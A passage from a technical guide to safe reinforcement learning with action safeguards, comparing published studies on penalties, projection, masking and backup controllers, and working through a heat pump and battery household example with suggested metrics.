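The evidence conflicts on which algorithms lead to more dependence on the safeguard. Both studies with encouraging results, on the drone and the navigating disc, used PPO, while the snakes were trained with Q-learning and the crossing robots with SAC. One possible explanation is that the critics in off-policy methods such as Q-learning and SAC can overrate actions that the safeguard never lets them try. But Hamilton and colleagues found dependence more often with PPO than with SAC. Their result is weak evidence,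 because SAC barely learned to dock. In the two-dimensional task with the formula-based safeguard and no penalty, it succeeded in 4% of attempts with the safeguard on, so removing the safeguard could not lower its success rate much. None of these studies separates the algorithm from the task well enough to show whether the algorithm affects dependence.

The task probably matters more. A penalty works best where the policy can earn its reward at some distance from the danger, as in an open field with a few obstacles. The aggressive snake, however, had to approach its rival to win, and the crossing robots had to pass close to one another. In such tasks a policy loses reward by avoiding the penalty, and to pursue the reward it has to learn exactly where the danger begins. Wu and colleagues, whose robots race for each other's touchdown line, deliberately keep the training safeguard in use for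 such tasks so that the policy can learn to work with it.

Chance also affects whether a policy depends on its safeguard. Hamilton and colleagues found that under identical settings, some seeds produced dependent policies and others didn't. A designer who wants to remove a safeguard therefore has to test the particular policy that will run, because one policy's success doesn't guarantee that another trained the same way will succeed.

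## Designing a safeguard that gives the learner useful feedback

Four of the research groups whose experiments are described above also give design advice, which seems to conflict. Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacing unsafe actions and penalising corrections. They advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller, because in their tests its solver sometimes failed, it intervened more often, and it was harder to code. Oh and colleagues recommend training and running the controller with the most permissive safeguard available, and they leave the reward unchanged. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recommend combining a filter during training with a squared correction penalty and safe resets. Markgraf and colleagues call the plain safeguarded environment, with no penalty and no gradients through the projection, a strong baseline, particularly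 where a good penalty weight is hard to find.

### Why the recommendations differ

Much of the conflict comes from what each group tested.

| Group | Form of correction | Penalty | Learners | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasowski and colleagues | all three | constant | PPO, TD3, SAC, DQN | balancing |
| Oh and colleagues | replacement by a fallback controller | none | SAC | driving to a target, driving in a circle |
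| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues | projection by a predictive filter | squared | PPO | flying a path that touches the limits |
| Markgraf and colleagues | projection | none or squared | TD3, A2C | balancing, energy, navigation |

The disagreement about penalties probably has to do with how each safeguard corrects unsafe actions. Oh and colleagues' fallback controller steers away from danger or stops the car, which usually earns less reward than continuing the task, so an unsafe proposal already reduces the learner's reward. Projection causes action aliasing, so a penalty can help the learner more. Oh and colleagues' theorem also concerns the best return a learner can eventually reach, whereas a penalty mostly affects how easily the learner reaches it.

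Krasowski and colleagues and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues hardly disagree about projection. The drone used by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues already had a predictive controller, which is the exception Krasowski and colleagues allow. Its task also differs from theirs, because a drone that has to fly along its limits leaves its path if a replacement action pushes it back towards the middle of the safe set.

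Markgraf and colleagues' advice is best read as a suggestion about what to train first. The plain version, without a penalty, did well in many of their tests, though not with A2C on the pendulum. A designer who starts with it at least learns whether there is a problem that a penalty might solve.

Sources also disagree about which action to record when the safeguard changes the learner's proposal. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic on the executed action and not only on the unsafe proposal. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say on-policy learners must use the proposed action. Both can be right, because the critic in PPO, an on-policy method, rates states and so has no action to learn from. The textbook's advice suits a critic that rates executed actions, as long as the policy update accounts for the safeguard.

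Nobody in this group disputes that the safeguard should be permissive. Krasowski and colleagues also want it to accept as many of the truly safe actions as possible, so that the learner can explore them.

### An order for the choices

This suggests working on the safe set first, because no penalty or learning algorithm can recover a good action that the safeguard rejects. The safeguard should also stay fixed during training if possible. *RECREG* (2026) trains a backup policy alongside the task policy. It argues that treating corrections as part of the environment doesn't resolve the errors a learned safeguard makes early on, and it changes the critic's update rule instead. A simpler remedy is to train the safeguard first and then freeze it. When Zhang and colleagues did this and trained a PPO policy under the frozen safeguard, the result was similar to training the two together.

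A mask is a good choice if the controller picks its actions from a list. The safeguard has to check every action at each step, so computation grows in proportion to the length of the list, but the learner's actions never need correcting. Dividing a continuous action into a few options just to use a mask isn't worthwhile. Krasowski and colleagues describe a driving study by Wang (2022) in which a controller with a mask over three actions reached the goal less often than one that used projection with continuous actions, possibly because three actions were too few.

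Some safeguards can test a proposed action but can't identify which other actions would pass. The natural choice is then to replace a rejected action with one from a backup controller that can always supply a safe action. Drawing random actions until one passes is worth trying if checks are fast and a fair share of actions pass. The evidence on which works better is mixed. Krasowski and colleagues think random actions may do better than a backup controller, but they also cite an energy study by Ceusters and colleagues (2023) in which the backup controller performed better.

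If the safeguard can describe a convex safe set, the designer can use either a ray mask or projection. The ray mask avoids aliasing and suits tasks whose best actions lie well inside the set. Projection suits tasks whose best actions lie on the edge, where a ray mask makes them hard to reach, but projection needs a fallback for when the solver fails.

**On-policy or off-policy learning.** An on-policy learner should record the proposed action, as explained in the section on learning tuples. The proposed action is also the safer default for an off-policy learner, because the critic can then learn what unsafe proposals lead to. The executed action is worth storing separately if another part of the system learns how the machine moves, as in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*.

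The right penalty depends on whether the best behaviour lies inside the safe set or at its edge. If it lies inside, the penalty and the task push the policy in the same direction, and the penalty's exact weight matters less. If it lies at the edge, a heavy penalty drives the policy away from the best actions, so the designer should start with no penalty or a very small one. With a rough model of the machine, the designer can use an ordinary optimiser to find where the best behaviour lies before training starts.

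The choice of penalty depends on whether the safeguard will stay on when the controller is in use. If it will, the designer can pick the penalty weight that gives the best return with the safeguard on, even if the policy would be useless without it. If the safeguard has to come off, the policy needs a stronger penalty that grows with the size of the correction, probably some training on near-accidents, and a separate test without the safeguard.

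A backup controller usually takes little computing time. A predictive filter can take up most of the training time, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that a barrier function can be much faster, if the designer can find one. Passing gradients through the projection takes the most computation, so it makes sense to try it only after training in the safeguarded environment has fallen short. If simulated steps run quickly, using that computing time for extra training may help more.

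### A house with a heat pump and a battery

CommonPower, the software library by Eichelbeck and colleagues, includes a household that suits a worked example. The learner sets the power of a heat pump and a battery once an hour. The house also has solar panels and appliances whose consumption the learner can't change. The room must stay between 18 and 24 °C. The reward is

$$r = -\big(p_{\text{grid}}\,\rho + c_{\text{comfort}}\,(T-T_{\text{set}})^2 + c_{\text{wear}}\,|p_{\text{battery}}|\big),$$

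where $p_{\text{grid}}$ is the power bought from the grid, $\rho$ its price, $T$ the room temperature and $T_{\text{set}}$ the temperature the residents want. The last term stands for wear on the battery.

The numbers from here on are illustrative, except where they come from a named study. The heat pump draws up to 3 kW and delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity. The battery holds 10 kWh and charges or discharges at up to 5 kW. The house loses 0.2 kW of heat for every degree of difference between indoors and outdoors, and stores 10 kWh of heat for every degree it warms. Electricity costs €0.20 per kWh at night, €0.40 in the evening and €0.30 on average. The residents want 21 °C, and $c_{\text{comfort}}$ is €0.10 per hour for a deviation of one degree.

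*The safe set.* Heat takes time to reach the room, so a safeguard that checks only the next hour may turn the heat pump on too late. CommonPower avoids this by planning several hours ahead, and it derives the safeguard automatically from the equations that describe the house. The plan also has to allow for wrong forecasts. Eichelbeck and colleagues tested this with a narrower band of 20 to 22 °C and an outdoor forecast that repeated the previous day. A predictive controller that treated the forecast as exact failed after about 30 hours, while versions that planned for forecast errors kept the room within its limits for all 48 hours.

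This protection makes the safeguard somewhat less permissive. If the outdoor temperature stays 3 °C below the forecast for 12 hours, the example house ends up about 0.6 °C colder than planned. A safeguard that needs one heating schedule to work for every possible forecast error has to keep a margin of that size, even though it can change the schedule every hour. With a 24-hour plan, the margin grows to about 1.1 °C. The plan should therefore be long enough to cover the delay in the heating, but not much longer.

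Projection is a reasonable choice here, even by the standards of Krasowski and colleagues, because the predictive model already exists. It also protects the battery schedule. Suppose that on an expensive evening the policy's action would turn the heat pump off and discharge a half-full battery at 3 kW, but the room needs at least 1 kW of heating power. Projection raises the heat pump to 1 kW and leaves the battery's discharge unchanged. Random replacement picks new random values for both. The battery's average power is then zero, so the house buys 3 kWh more on average, at a cost of €1.20, even though only the heat pump setting was wrong.

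CommonPower's version of replacement is less random than this. It accepts any action that satisfies the constraints, so the result depends on where the solver starts. If the solver fails, a thermostat set to 21 °C with the battery idle would be a sensible backup.

Eichelbeck and colleagues used PPO for this house, so the learning tuple should contain the proposed action, as in CommonPower, to avoid biased updates. Each training day should also begin with a reset to a safe state, because a cold floor on a freezing night can make it impossible to keep the room above 18 °C.

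*The penalty.* The heat pump's best behaviour is inside the limits. Keeping the room one degree cooler saves about €0.02 an hour, so at a constant price the best temperature is only 0.1 °C below the set point. Heating early to avoid the evening price moves the temperature by perhaps another degree. If the comfort weight were below about €0.003, the best steady temperature would be 18 °C, which is at the limit. The battery is different because its cheapest schedule often fills it completely and then empties it.

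A penalty proportional to the size of the correction could start at €0.10 per kW for the heat pump and €0.02 per kW for the battery. If the policy proposes turning the heat pump off when the room needs 1 kW, the penalty is €0.10, a third of the average price of that electricity. This is large enough for the policy to learn the difference between a bad proposal and a slightly bad one. The smaller battery penalty still discourages the policy from trying to charge a full battery, without teaching it to leave the battery half empty. CommonPower's built-in distance penalty has no separate weights for each device, so the designer would have to add this version.

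To see whether the heat pump's weight is too large, suppose the policy's average proposal is on the safety limit, with exploration noise of 0.5 kW. The average correction is 0.2 kW, which adds a penalty of €0.02 an hour, or about €0.48 a day. On a cold day when the house draws 2 kW on average, the electricity costs €14.40, so the penalty is about 3% of the bill. With a weight of €1 per kW, the penalty would be a third of the bill, and the policy would heat the house more than necessary to avoid it.

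These weights are for corrections measured in kilowatts. Many learning programs instead scale every action to run from −1 to 1. On that scale, one kilowatt is 0.67 units for the heat pump and 0.2 for the battery, so using the same weight for both would penalise heat pump corrections more than three times as heavily per kilowatt.

The designer should still train a version without a penalty. On a similar house, Markgraf and colleagues found that every penalty they tried made TD3 worse, while A2C improved slightly. PPO is more like A2C than TD3, so a penalty is worth trying here, but it may not help.

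The safeguard can stay on while the controller is running, since it has to solve only one small problem an hour. The policy therefore doesn't need to learn to work without it, and there is little reason to use computing time on gradients through the projection.

### What to measure

The program should log the proposed action, the executed action, the state and the reward before any penalty at every step. From these the designer can calculate everything else:

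- the return without penalties, with the safeguard on and, in simulation, with it off
- the intervention rate, and the average size of the corrections in the steps that needed one
- the roughness of the executed actions
- the number and size of violations.

The rate and size of corrections should be measured separately. A 1 kW correction in one hour out of ten suggests an occasional serious mistake, while a 0.1 kW correction every hour suggests a policy that stays close to the limit, yet both average 0.1 kW over all hours.

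Krasowski and colleagues calculate the intervention rate for masking from the size of the safe action set, relative to its size at the balanced position, because a masked agent can't propose unsafe actions to count. This rate therefore isn't directly comparable with the share of corrected steps under projection.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections become rarer and smaller while the return rises | The policy is learning to propose safe actions | Keep training |
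| Corrections stay large and the return stays low | Action aliasing, or an on-policy learner that records executed actions | Check the tuple, then add a distance penalty |
| Many small corrections, good return | The policy runs along the edge of the safe set | Leave it, if the safeguard stays on |
| Few corrections, poor return | The penalty is too heavy, or the learner has a problem unrelated to safety | Train again without the penalty |
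| Frequent corrections and rough control | The policy and safeguard are working against each other | Raise the penalty, or make the safeguard plan for the next correction too |
| Good return with the safeguard, poor without | The policy depends on the safeguard | Keep the safeguard on |
| Better return without the safeguard, no violations | The safeguard rejects useful safe actions | Make it more permissive |
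| Violations with the safeguard on | A wrong model, softened limits or an unsafe starting state | Repair the safeguard before changing the reward |

The first pattern appeared in Zhou and colleagues' drifting car. Early in training, the filter changed the planned turns heavily, but episodes still ended prematurely. Later, the policy proposed smoother turns, and the filter corrected them less.

These patterns are clues, and some have more than one explanation. A policy may get a better return without the safeguard by breaking the limits, so the table counts a better return only when there are no violations. A low intervention rate can also mean that the policy has become too cautious. In the house, such a policy might hold the room at 21 °C all day and never take advantage of the cheap night price. The residents would be comfortable and the safeguard would rarely intervene, but the electricity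 bill would be higher than necessary.

For that reason, the designer also needs an outside benchmark for the house's learned controller. CommonPower can generate a predictive controller from the same model, and the learner can be judged by whether it achieves a lower cost on the same days. If both controllers' costs are too high, the designer can rerun the predictive controller with looser safety margins to see how much of its cost comes from those margins.

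The designer also needs enough training runs to tell a real improvement from luck. When Eichelbeck and colleagues trained PPO on the house with limits of 18 and 24 °C, the total cost for one day ranged from 8.34 to 9.21 over five seeds, a spread of about 10%, although the settings were the same and the forecasts were perfect. A penalty that seems to cut the cost by 3% in a single run may have had no effect, so each version of the safeguard needs testing with several seeds and on a range of days, including the coldest.
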